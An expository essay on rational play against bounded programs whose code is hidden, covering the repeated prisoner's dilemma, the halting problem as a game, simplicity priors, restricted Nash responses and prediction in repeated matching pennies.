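# Rational play against opponents whose source code is unknown and bounded

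## What it means to play against a program you cannot read

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard models assume that each player knows the rules, the payoffs on both sides and, usually, that the other player is rational. A smaller body of work, on the border with computability theory (the study of what computer programs can and cannot work out), makes one or both of the players a program. A player who cannot read the opposing program faces a hidden-code opponent, and has to act on some assumption about what sort of program it is. Often the player also knows that the opponent is bounded, meaning that it has limited memory, running time or code length.

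The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known contests of this kind in the early 1980s. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. Each program played every other program hundreds of times, and its author had to write it without knowing which programs it would meet. Some twenty years later, an entrant named Li won a rerun of the contest. According to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Li guessed which familiar programs other people would submit. His program used the first six rounds of each match to identify the opposing program from its replies, then switched to the best strategy against it. It won only because Li had guessed the field correctly. The opening rounds could not distinguish a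 program that always cooperates from one that cooperates until its opponent defects. Li therefore gave up the chance to exploit programs that always cooperate, but few of those were entered.

What should a player in Li's position assume about the opponent, and how does the best response change with the assumption?

### Games, best responses and guarantees

A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. In a game with a single move, the strategy is that move, and in a repeated game it specifies a move after every possible history. A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against a given opponent or a given belief about opponents.

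In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the matcher earns 2q − 1 on average by playing heads and 1 − 2q by playing tails. Against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, the best response is therefore to play heads every time, which earns an average of 0.2 a round. When q is one half, both moves earn 0 on average.

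A mixed strategy chooses among moves (or among whole programs) at random with set probabilities, as when a player flips a coin to decide. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed moves, since one player would always want to switch. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

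The guarantee is the most a player can secure whatever the opponent does. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, calls this the "safety level". A matcher who settles on a fixed move secures only −1, because the opponent might show the other side, while one who flips a fair coin secures 0. But the coin earns 0 against every opponent, even one who always shows heads, from whom the matcher could have taken 1 a round.

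The prisoner's dilemma has a different shape. With the payoffs Axelrod used, which have become the common ones, the table runs as follows (the player's payoff first, then the opponent's):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 1 + 4q and cooperating earns 3q, so defecting earns 1 + q more, which is always at least 1. In a single round against an opponent whose move cannot depend on the player's, defection is therefore the best response to every belief about the opponent, and it guarantees at least 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer the 3 they get from mutual cooperation.

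Beliefs start to matter once the opponent is reactive, meaning that its later moves depend on the player's earlier ones. Tit for tat, the program that won Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Over ten rounds against it, constant defection earns 14 (5, then nine 1s), constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating until a defection in the last round earns 32. Against a program that always cooperates, constant defection earns 50.

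Tit for tat and grim trigger make the same moves as long as the player cooperates, so the player can tell them apart only by defecting and watching the response. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Over ten rounds, steady cooperation earns 30 points against either program. A player who defects in the first round and then cooperates earns 29 against tit for tat but only 5 against grim trigger. Even a player who defected in every round would earn only 14 against grim trigger.

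### Turing machines and the halting problem

The usual mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It is a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on a tape that never runs out. Turing machines can calculate anything an ordinary computer can, and a universal Turing machine can run any other machine whose code is on its tape. A computable strategy is a rule that some program can carry out, always giving a move after finitely many steps. The definition requires finitely many steps because many programs never stop.

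The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input, and no program can do this correctly in every case. A program is a sequence of characters, as Bernstein points out in *The Halting Problem*, so one program can take another's code, or its own, as input. If a program H could solve the halting problem, we could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when run on its own code. G loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When G runs on its own code, it therefore loops if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of a table of all programs against all codes, where each program runs on its own code.

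Reading the opponent's code may not be enough to tell a player what move it will make. The player can run the code and wait, but if it has produced no move after a million steps, it may still produce one on the next step, or never.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe a related problem that arises even with unlimited computing power. Suppose two Turing machines play matching pennies, each with the other's full source code. Both are deterministic, so each will definitely show either heads or tails. But if each could predict the other, whichever machine was about to lose would switch, so no pair of moves is consistent. If each instead simulates the other, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither machine ever moves. Classical game theory avoids the problem by letting the players randomise. It can also be avoided if one player can compute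 for longer than the other ever does, since that player can run the other's code to the end and respond.

### Three bounds and three states of knowledge

"Bounded" can mean several things, and they come apart.

A memory bound limits how much of the past the opponent can track. The standard model is the finite automaton. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a move for each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the other player's last move. Grim trigger needs two states, one for "nobody has defected yet" and one for "somebody has". A memory bound can greatly reduce the number of possible opponents. By Halpern's count, a prisoner's dilemma of n rounds has 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 1) strategies, a 308-digit number when n is ten. Automata with at most two states can play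 only 26 different strategies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A bound on running time limits the number of steps the opponent may take before it moves. The halting problem is then no obstacle to a player who has the code and enough time, because that player can run the program for the permitted number of steps and see its move.

If an opponent's program is at most n bits long, there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs it could be, but the bound doesn't limit how much time or memory the program uses. A program that shows heads or tails according to the binary digits of pi is short, yet it needs more time and memory as the match goes on. A program that reads its moves from a table of a thousand recorded coin flips is long but runs quickly.

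A player may be able to see the opponent's code, only its moves, or nothing at all. If the code is readable, the player can study or simulate the opponent before moving. Games in which each side submits a program that may read the other's code are called program games. If the player sees only moves, the evidence arrives one round at a time and never fully identifies the program, because some of its instructions may not have run yet. If the player doesn't cooperate in round fifteen, for example, a program that defects unless the other side cooperates in that round looks just like one that always defects. If the player sees nothing, as in a game with a single simultaneous move, the player has only a prior belief about opponents and any bound they know.

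### The simplicity prior

One such belief, the simplicity prior, is meant to cover every program. It is also known as the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. It gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If all 2ⁿ strings of n bits counted as programs, the weights would add up to 1 at every length and to infinity overall. Programs are therefore encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

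The weight of a record of moves x is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all programs whose output begins with x, where n is the program's length in bits. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) equivalently describes this weight as the probability that a universal machine prints something beginning with x when fair coin flips supply its program. To find the probability that the next move is heads, the player divides the weight of x followed by heads by the weight of x.

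If the opponent has shown heads ten times, "print heads forever" and "print heads ten times, then tails forever" both fit the record. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first's weight, so the prediction strongly favours heads.

That reasoning depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that on a suitably contrived universal machine, the program that switches is the shorter one. Any two universal machines agree on program lengths up to a constant, so the predictions of their priors almost surely converge as the record grows. This helps in a very long match, but not much after ten moves, because the constant can be too large for ten moves to outweigh.

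The simplicity prior also cannot be computed. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and for programs that have printed nothing so far, this runs into the halting problem again. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ⁿ each time another finishes printing x, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes. The running total only rises, but one can never tell how much further it will go. Predictions are harder to approximate, because each divides one rising total by another, and the ratio can rise or fall.

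Limits on program length and running time remove the obstacle. If the player considers only programs of at most 20 bits and runs each for 1,000 steps, there are about two million candidates and two billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Filan and colleagues study a smoother version, called a speed prior, which keeps every program but gives one with n bits and running time t a weight of 2⁻ⁿ/t. Doubling a program's running time therefore lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The result is computable, but in the worst case the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the record, and Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

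Neth cites a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show the drawback, which is that every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. The construction is again diagonal, computing at each step what the prior predicts and writing down the opposite. In matching pennies, that sequence is the moves of an opponent who runs the player's own prediction method and then plays to defeat it. But if the player's prior covers every program within certain limits, this opponent must be a program that exceeds them. A capped prior is therefore safe against opponents that stay within the cap. The prior must give positive weight to the strategy the opponent actually uses, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth.

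A prior over sequences also treats the opponent's moves as unaffected by what the player does. If the opponent reacts to the player, the player has to put the weights on programs that take the player's moves as input.

### Four assumptions about the opponent

Go back to the matcher who has watched a hidden-code opponent show heads ten times in a row.

A matcher who assumes that the opponent is a simple program will play heads. The matcher weights programs by the simplicity prior or a computable stand-in, discards those that the record rules out, and chooses whatever earns the most on average against the rest. This method requires very little prior knowledge, but it is vulnerable to an opponent built to look simple for ten rounds.

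Li assumed more narrowly that the opponent belongs to a known bounded class. If the class is automata with at most two states, the matcher can list all of them, rule out those that would have shown tails by now, and work out a best response to the rest. If several candidates remain, the matcher still needs to assign them weights. A short list lets the matcher learn quickly, but it also leads to confident mistakes when the real opponent isn't on it.

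If the opponent is rational and knows both players' payoffs, it plays matching pennies by flipping a fair coin. The ten heads were then a 1-in-1,024 accident, and nothing the matcher does next will earn more than 0 on average. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, the same assumption leads both players to defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a slight chance that the opponent follows some other strategy can be enough to make cooperation rational, and so can a slight chance that the opponent suspects the player has such doubts.

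Finally, the matcher may decline to guess. If the opponent could be any program, including one designed to exploit the matcher's patterns, the safe course is to choose the strategy with the best guaranteed average. In matching pennies, that means flipping a fair coin, which averages 0 a round against any opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it means defecting, which earns at least 1 a round. However, defecting for ten rounds against tit for tat earns only 14 of the 32 points available.

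## The halting game: guessing whether the other player's program stops

The halting game is a version of matching pennies in which one player, H, guesses whether the other player's program, G, will ever halt. H wins if the guess is right. The game comes from *Game Theory vs The Halting Problem* (2016), an unsigned blog post whose writer assumed that others had already had the idea many times and asked readers where to find the literature.

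| | G halts | G runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| **H answers yes** | H wins | G wins |
| **H answers no** | G wins | H wins |

The computer scientist Leonid Levin describes a different "Halting Game" in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020). One player claims that a certain machine stops within a set number of steps, and the other checks positions on a board for an error. Neither player has to guess, because the player making the claim has a winning strategy exactly when the claim is true.

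### Why both players flip coins

As in matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If H always answers yes, G should run forever. But then H should switch to no, in which case G should halt.

The only equilibrium is again for both players to flip fair coins, since either choice wins half the time against a fair coin. A program can play G's part by flipping a coin and then either stopping or looping forever.

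According to the post, computer scientists who call the halting problem undecidable really mean that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. That seems hasty, because the table describes one choice by each of two players, while undecidability concerns one program's answers about every possible G, most of which have nothing to do with H. For any single G that uses no coins, H has a perfect pure strategy, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is right. But no program can pick the right one for every G. The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* makes the same point about payoffs. If an agent always chose whichever of two answers had the higher payoff, we could make it solve the halting problem by rewarding correct answers, so no program can be such an agent.

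*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) links games and undecidability more closely. Its argument uses a game in which every strategy loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that could decide halting could check whether the opposing program will ever produce a move and, if so, run it to see the move and play whatever beats it. It would then win against everyone, which is impossible in such a game, so no program can decide halting.

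### When G can read H

The diagonal program behind Turing's theorem runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. This defeats any deterministic H, but not one that flips coins, because H's answer in the simulation may differ from its answer in the game. In the comments under the post, the writer therefore gives H random bits that G doesn't know.

With random bits, the highest probability of winning that H can guarantee is one half. Guessing by a fair coin flip wins half the time against any G, and for every H there is some G against which it wins at most half the time.

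To prove this, let H be any program that reads G's code, flips coins, and gives an answer with probability 1. (A program that flips a coin until it gets heads stops with probability 1, even though an endless run of tails is logically possible.) Let G be a program that contains H's code and can read its own. At each stage n = 1, 2, 3, …, G runs H on G's code for n steps, once for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n coin flips. H can't use more than n flips in n steps, so this covers every way the first n steps could go.

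G then computes the share of sequences on which H has answered yes and the share on which H has answered no. Neither share can fall from one stage to the next, and they approach the true probabilities of H's two answers. G loops forever if the yes share passes one half, halts if the no share does, and otherwise moves on to the next stage.

If H answers "yes" more than half the time, G eventually detects this and loops, so H is right only when it answers "no", which is less than half the time. If H answers "no" more than half the time, G halts, and H is right only when it answers "yes". If H's odds are exactly even, neither share ever passes one half, so G keeps counting forever and H is right half the time, when it answers "no".

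For example, H might flip two coins and answer no only if both land tails. Three quarters of the sequences eventually produce a yes, so G loops and H wins 25% of the time.

Flipping a coin therefore gives H the best guarantee it can get. G can hold H to this limit without randomness, but H must flip coins and keep the results secret. If H generates its "random" bits from a formula and a starting number that both appear in its code, G can run the same formula and win every time.

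### The post's proposed test for H

In the post, H must maximise its chance of being right about every program, and the writer doesn't know whether any H can do this. A comment suggests a more definite test, in which H should answer yes with exactly the probability that G halts, whatever G is.

No H can pass. If G uses no coins, it halts with probability 0 or 1, so H would have to answer yes with probability 1 if G halts and with probability 0 if it doesn't. We could then decide the halting problem without coins by running H on all coin sequences as just described, waiting until the probability of one answer passes one half, and printing that answer. This procedure would always stop, because H gives an answer with probability 1, and it would always be right. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

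The original task is impossible for the same reason, since the best possible success rate against a G without coins is 100%. Lowering the standard doesn't help much, because if H were right even 51% of the time about each program without coins, the same count would turn it into a perfect halting decider.

### Giving G a deadline

All of this assumes that there is no limit on how long G can run before it halts. If G must instead either halt within T steps or run forever, and H knows T, then H can win every time by waiting T steps and answering yes if G has stopped and no if it hasn't.

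If H has G's code and G flips no coins, H can run a copy of G before the game. If the code is hidden, H can watch G run, as long as the rules let H answer after G has started. Watching also works when G flips coins, whereas a copy might get different flips. A hostile G gains nothing by reading H's code, because it would have to simulate H's T steps of waiting to learn H's answer, and by then it is too late to halt.

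However, H needs T steps. Levin considers a deadline of 2ⁿ steps for an input of length n and states that no method can decide every case in substantially fewer steps. For a 40-bit input, the deadline is about a trillion steps. If H has to answer much sooner, it may guess wrong again, because G may have time to simulate H and do the opposite of what it predicts.

A limit on G's size also limits how long G can run before halting. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two tape symbols takes when started on a blank tape, so any such machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and was checked with the program Coq. If H knows that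 G is a five-state machine of this kind, H only has to simulate G for about 47 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer a second or so.

Before the proof, this number was only a conjecture. The project's website, bbchallenge, says its members used it as a cut-off and marked every machine still running then as undecided. If H had used the same cut-off before the proof, it would have given the same answers as it would today, though without a proof that they were all correct. But no program can calculate S(n) for every n, because such a program would provide a deadline for every G and so solve the halting problem.

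### Hidden code and no evidence

If H can't read the code and has to answer before G starts, it has only a prior belief to go on. Its best response is to answer yes if it thinks G is more likely than not to halt. Estimating that probability is much harder than choosing an answer once H has the estimate.

For Turing machines with one state and two symbols, we can work out by hand what share halt. Each machine has one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Each instruction writes a 0 or a 1, moves left or right, and then either halts or continues, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 machines. On a tape of zeros, half of them halt on the first step. The other half move to another zero and repeat the same instruction forever. Since exactly half the machines halt, H can do no better than guess.

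For larger programs, the answer depends heavily on the programming language. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) point out that in some universal languages most programs halt, or hang, for trivial reasons. For example, most Turing machines whose tape has an end run off it fairly quickly, so a program can correctly classify nearly all of them. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the same was true for tapes that are endless in both directions. They also study optimal machines, on which programs are at most a constant number of bits longer than on any other machine. On these machines, the share of programs of at most n bits that halt does not approach a limit as n grows.

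*Most programs stop quickly or never halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008) compares two kinds of universal machine. On an ordinary one, the share of n-bit programs that halt stays above some positive number once n is large enough. On a machine where no halting program is the beginning of another, the share shrinks towards zero, because a longer string of bits is more likely to begin with a shorter program that has already halted. The paper also mentions a machine by Langdon and Poli on which the share seems to be about 1/√n. At 100 bits that is about 10%, so H should answer no.

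Chaitin's constant, Ω, combines programs of all lengths into a single probability. It is the chance that a program halts if fair coin flips supply its bits one at a time, on a machine where no halting program is the beginning of another. It equals the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all halting programs, where n is the program's length. The simplicity prior uses this encoding, so an H who holds that prior should answer yes if Ω is above one half.

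Ω also depends on the machine. We can modify any suitable universal machine by adding one bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the new machine runs the rest of the program as before, so it is still universal. If a leading 1 makes the new machine halt at once, the halting probability is one half plus half of the old Ω, and H should answer yes. If a leading 1 makes it loop instead, the halting probability is half of the old Ω, and H should answer no.

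No program can compute Ω to arbitrary accuracy. As with the simplicity prior, we can only add up the weights of programs as they stop, and the total rises towards Ω. If H knew the first 20 binary digits of Ω, it could work out whether any program of at most 20 bits stops. It would wait for the total to reach those digits, and any such program still running would never stop, because adding its weight would push the total past Ω. H needs only the first digit to choose a single answer for a program it knows nothing about, and that digit is obvious on the two modified machines above.

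These counts are weak evidence about a G that somebody wrote for a purpose. An author who wants a result will usually write a program that stops, while an author who wants to keep a service running will write one that doesn't. H may learn more from who wrote G and why than from any average over all programs.

### Watching for a while without a deadline

H can improve on its prior if it may watch G run before answering, even when G has no deadline. Calude and Stay work through an example machine with eight three-bit programs. Two halt at step 1, one each halts at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and the other two never halt.

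If H has to answer at once, it should answer yes and will be right 75% of the time. If G is still running after step 5, six programs remain, four of which halt, so the chance of halting is two thirds. That chance falls to three fifths after step 8, one half after step 14 and one third after step 15, when H should switch to no. If H watches for 15 steps and then answers, it gets seven of the eight programs right, and if it watches for 16, it gets all eight right. But H can do this only because Calude and Stay give it the whole table, and for a universal machine no program can calculate the last halting time for every program length.

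Their main theorem shows that, for any k, H can compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of halting later. With k = 10, H could wait until T and, if the program is still running, answer that it will never halt, with less than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

The theorem depends on Calude and Stay's "working hypothesis", which assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. Given this distribution, H can find a running time beyond which almost no probability remains, and the theorem follows quickly. The main question is whether H should believe the hypothesis.

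On many machines, a computable waiting time T is not always long enough for programs drawn uniformly at random. Suppose a program can carry extra bits that it never reads, and consider the k-bit program that runs longest before halting. One in every 2ᵏ longer programs begins with those same bits and takes just as long. For fewer than one program in 2ᵏ to halt after H stops watching, H must watch for at least that long, and this time grows faster than any computable function of k. Bienvenu and colleagues likewise find that the busy beaver function governs how long one must wait for all but a given fraction of the halting programs to stop. Relying on a computable T therefore assumes that extremely slow programs are rarer than they would be in a uniform draw.

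Calude and Stay defend the hypothesis partly by showing that late stopping times are sparse. We can describe the time at which an n-bit program stops by giving the program and an instruction to count its steps. Most large numbers have no description that short, so they cannot be the stopping time of an n-bit program. After a little more than 2²ⁿ steps, the share of later times at which such a program could stop falls towards zero. However, one such time is enough for G to halt, so although the result restricts when a late program can stop, it's less clear that it makes stopping unlikely.

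The waiting times are also enormous. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers in turn and halt if it finds a counterexample, and Calude and Stay cite a version that is 3,484 bits long. Their threshold for a program of that length is more than 2⁶⁹⁶⁹ steps, and they agree that nobody could run a program for that long. This G isn't hostile, and H can read every line of it, but H still can't tell whether it halts without settling the conjecture.

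H can never confirm that a program won't stop just by watching it run. The same difficulty arises in repeated games, where "will this program ever defect?" can be a halting question.

### When G is probably simple but may be hostile

So far H has either trusted a prior or guarded against an opponent that can read its code. Now suppose H is unsure which case it faces. With probability p, G is a simple program that ignores H and halts with probability 0.8. Otherwise G is an adversary that knows how likely H is to give each answer, but not the results of H's coin flips. H has to answer before seeing anything.

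If H answers yes with probability y, it beats the simple program with probability 0.8y + 0.2(1 − y), which is 0.2 + 0.6y. The adversary always does the opposite of H's likelier answer, so H beats it with probability y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller. H's overall chance of winning is therefore

p(0.2 + 0.6y) + (1 − p) × min(y, 1 − y).

Below y = ½, raising y helps against both kinds of G, so H should set y to at least ½. Above ½, raising y gains 0.6p per unit against the simple program and loses 1 − p per unit against the adversary. The gain is larger when 0.6p > 1 − p, or p > 0.625. H should therefore flip a fair coin (y = ½) when p is at most 0.625 and always answer yes (y = 1) when p is higher.

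| Probability that G is simple (p) | Fair coin wins | Always yes wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.625 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

At p = 0.9, H wins 72% of games by always answering yes, all against the simple program and none against the adversary. If H has misjudged p and it is actually 0.5, the same strategy wins only 40%, while flipping a coin would win 50%.

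The switch is sudden because the adversary can fully cancel the simple program's tendency to halt until p reaches 0.625. At p = 0.5, it does this by halting 20% of the time, which brings the overall chance of halting down to one half, so H gains nothing by favoring either answer. As p rises, the adversary must halt less often to keep the balance. At p = 0.625 it never halts, so it can't compensate for any further increase. If the simple program halts with some other probability h above one half, the threshold is 1/(2h). For example, a simple program that halts 60% of the time justifies always answering yes only if H is more than 83% sure of facing it.

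### The restricted Nash response

This is a small case of a general method, the restricted Nash response. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, devised it for a player who has a model of the opponent but doesn't fully trust that model. In their example, the player has met the opposing program before, but its designer has probably changed it since. The player might expect the new version to play 75% of hands just like the old one and want protection against whatever it does in the rest.

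The player builds a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise do anything. The player then finds an equilibrium of that game and plays their own strategy from it. This is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. In the halting game, the model is the program that halts 80% of the time, and the adversary is the opponent when it doesn't have to follow the model.

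Johanson and his colleagues prove that the restricted Nash response is also the best a player can do under a cap on losses. They call a strategy ε-safe if no opponent can push its payoff more than ε below the value of the game, which is the payoff the player can guarantee. For any p above 0, the restricted Nash response has some worst-case loss ε, and no other ε-safe strategy does better against the model. This is because the free part of the opponent already does as much damage as possible, so the player loses exactly ε there, while another ε-safe strategy would lose at most ε. If that other strategy also did better against the model, it would do better in the modified game as a whole, and the original strategy would not have been a best response.

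The value of the halting game is one half. If H lets its worst case drop to 25% (ε = 0.25), the best it can do against the simple program is to answer yes three quarters of the time, which wins 65%. Between flipping a coin and always answering yes, each percentage point H gives up in the worst case adds 0.6 of a point against the simple program. Because this rate is constant, H has no reason to stop partway unless it has set itself a limit.

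The player gets a better tradeoff in poker. Johanson and his colleagues tested the method on two-player Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes, and found that giving up a little profit against the model could make a strategy far harder to exploit. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. They first computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs. The response to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 a hand, but did so badly against seven other programs that it lost an average of 142 a hand across all eight, including A60.

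They then chose p for each model so that the worst-case loss was close to 100. The restricted Nash response to A60 beat A60 by only 582, but it averaged a gain of 78 across the eight programs. A near-equilibrium strategy that used no opponent model beat A60 by 93 and averaged 56.

Those figures partly reflect which opponents were in the test, so playing against programs that nobody modelled is a harder test. For this, Johanson and his colleagues built two players that switched between counter-strategies during a match of 1,000 hands. One chose among four best responses and the other among four restricted Nash responses. Against two outside programs from the 2006 computer poker competition, the player with restricted Nash responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, and the player with best responses did poorly.

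The method still needs a model to start from. Johanson and his colleagues typically built theirs from five million observed hands. In a single round of the halting game, H has no record of G's play and must get both the 0.8 and the p from another source.

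## Repeated matching pennies: predicting a hidden program move by move

In a repeated game, the player has a record of how the opponent has played, which H lacked in the halting game. In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) study an endless match of matching pennies between two programs. A pursuer tries to show the same side as an evader, who tries to show the opposite side. Each player picks a program before the match, without seeing the other's. In every round, each program takes the record of who won the earlier rounds as input and outputs a 0 or a 1.

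A player's payoff is the share of rounds it wins in the long run. If that share never settles, the payoff is the midpoint of the range it keeps swinging across. A pursuer whose program always halts can work out the evader's earlier moves from seeing only who won each round, because it can recompute its own earlier moves.

A player with a fair coin could secure one half, as in a single round. But Brand and Dowe's programs can't flip coins, so a player can randomise only once, when choosing a program. To imitate endless coin flips, the player would have to choose evenly among all infinite sequences of bits, and there are too many of those for each to have its own program.

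### No equilibrium when every program halts

Suppose both players must choose programs that always give a move, and the evader picks one at random from some distribution. We can number these programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their probabilities add up to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is an X such that the evader's program is among programs 0 to X with probability at least 1 − ε.

The pursuer's program contains those X + 1 programs. It counts its errors so far, d, and plays the move that program d would play on the current record. If the evader chose program x, the pursuer makes at most x errors, because after x errors it is running the evader's program and wins every later round. A finite number of losses doesn't affect the long-run share, so the pursuer earns at least 1 − ε.

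For example, the evader might pick the first program on some list with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The chance that it picks one of the first ten is then 1,023 in 1,024. With that probability, a pursuer who copies those ten will lose at most nine rounds in the entire match.

The evader can do the same to any distribution the pursuer commits to, by playing the opposite of each copied move. Both players would therefore have to earn 1 in an equilibrium, since otherwise one of them could gain by switching. But the two payoffs always add up to 1, so there is no equilibrium. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because the players have infinitely many programs to choose from. Brand and Dowe compare this to the game of naming the highest number, which has no equilibrium either.

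Without coins, then, neither player can guarantee anything above 0, and whoever knows the other's distribution has the advantage. Li had this kind of advantage in the rerun of Axelrod's tournament. The proof doesn't include a method for gaining this advantage. No program can list all the programs that always halt, so someone who knows which ones matter has to write them into the pursuer's code.

### Why the pursuer wins when programs may run forever

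Brand and Dowe next allow any program and count a program that never answers as playing 0. One pursuer program then beats every evader. It works through a list of all programs, which a computer can generate because it no longer has to check which ones halt. After d errors, the pursuer runs program d on the current record. If program d outputs 1, the pursuer also outputs 1. If program d outputs 0 or runs forever, the pursuer never answers, so both moves count as 0. The pursuer therefore loses at most x rounds to program x.

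The evader can't use the same method to differ from the pursuer. To differ from a program that runs forever, it would have to output 1, which requires detecting that the program will never stop. The halting problem therefore makes contradicting a program harder than copying it. This version of the game also has an equilibrium, since the pursuer earns 1 with its copying program and the evader earns 0 whatever it does.

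No referee could run such a match, however, because nobody can always tell whether a silent program will still output 1.

Brand and Dowe also show how much a pursuer could learn from a record that settled such questions. Suppose the evader plays 1 in round n if the nth program on some fixed list runs forever, and 0 if it halts. No program can produce this sequence, but a pursuer can learn it. The pursuer runs the next 1,023 programs in parallel and outputs 1 only if at least 512 of them halt. If it already knows the evader's move in that round, it can work out its own output from the result, and so learn whether at least 512 programs halt. Each such round halves the range of possible counts, so ten rounds give the exact number. The pursuer can then run all 1,023 programs until that many have halted, and conclude that the rest never will.

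Ten rounds are thus enough for 1,023 predictions, though the pursuer must use a few of those rounds to count the next batch. To get started, it has to guess some of the evader's moves. Brand and Dowe prove that a pursuer that can randomize can learn every sequence of this type with probability 1, and that no deterministic pursuer can learn them all.

### Trying candidates in turn or taking a vote

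These theorems guarantee a finite number of errors, but the number may be very large. Suppose the pursuer knows that the evader is one of 1,024 ten-bit programs, all of which answer promptly. The evader shows heads every time and is last on the pursuer's list. Each other candidate shows tails only in the round that matches its place on the list. A pursuer who tries the candidates in order plays tails in each of the first 1,023 rounds and loses all of them.

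If the candidates vote instead, and each drops out after its first error, at most one candidate predicts tails in any round. The pursuer therefore plays heads and wins until round 1,023, when the two remaining candidates split their votes. That is the only round it can lose. Lecture notes from MIT call the general method the halving algorithm. The pursuer follows the majority of the candidates that have never been wrong, then removes those that got the latest round wrong. Every error removes at least half of the remaining candidates, and 1,024 candidates can be halved only ten times before one is left, so the pursuer makes at most ten errors.

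No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than ten wrong predictions for every list of 1,024 candidate programs. If the list contains a program for every possible sequence of ten moves, one of them plays the opposite of the pursuer's prediction in each of the first ten rounds.

The simplicity prior extends the vote to programs of every length. Each n-bit program starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the encoding described earlier keeps the total at or below 1. In each round, the pursuer plays the move whose supporters have more weight, then removes every program that was wrong. When the pursuer makes an error, the programs it removes hold at least half of the remaining weight. After m errors, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ. An n-bit evader's own program is never wrong, so its 2⁻ⁿ is still part of that total. It follows that

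2⁻ⁿ ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, and so m ≤ n.

The predictor makes at most ten errors against a ten-bit evader and at most 100 against a 100-bit evader, while trying 100-bit candidates one at a time could lead to about 10³⁰ errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also gives the limit as the number of bits of information in the sequence.

The proof also covers reactive evaders, as long as each candidate program takes the record of past moves as input, because the pursuer only has to predict the evader's next move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a move can change the opponent's later play, so correctly predicting the next move isn't enough to decide what to do.

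Even a pursuer who knows the odds will make errors against an evader who randomizes. If the evader shows heads with probability two thirds, independently in each round, the pursuer's best strategy is to guess heads every time and be wrong in a third of the rounds. A pursuer who guessed heads only two thirds of the time, to match the odds, would be wrong in four ninths of the rounds. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* studies a predictor that uses the simplicity prior and always guesses the likelier move. Over a long match, its extra errors grow only with the square root of the number of errors made by a pursuer who knows the odds, so its error rate also approaches one third.

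### Candidates that never answer

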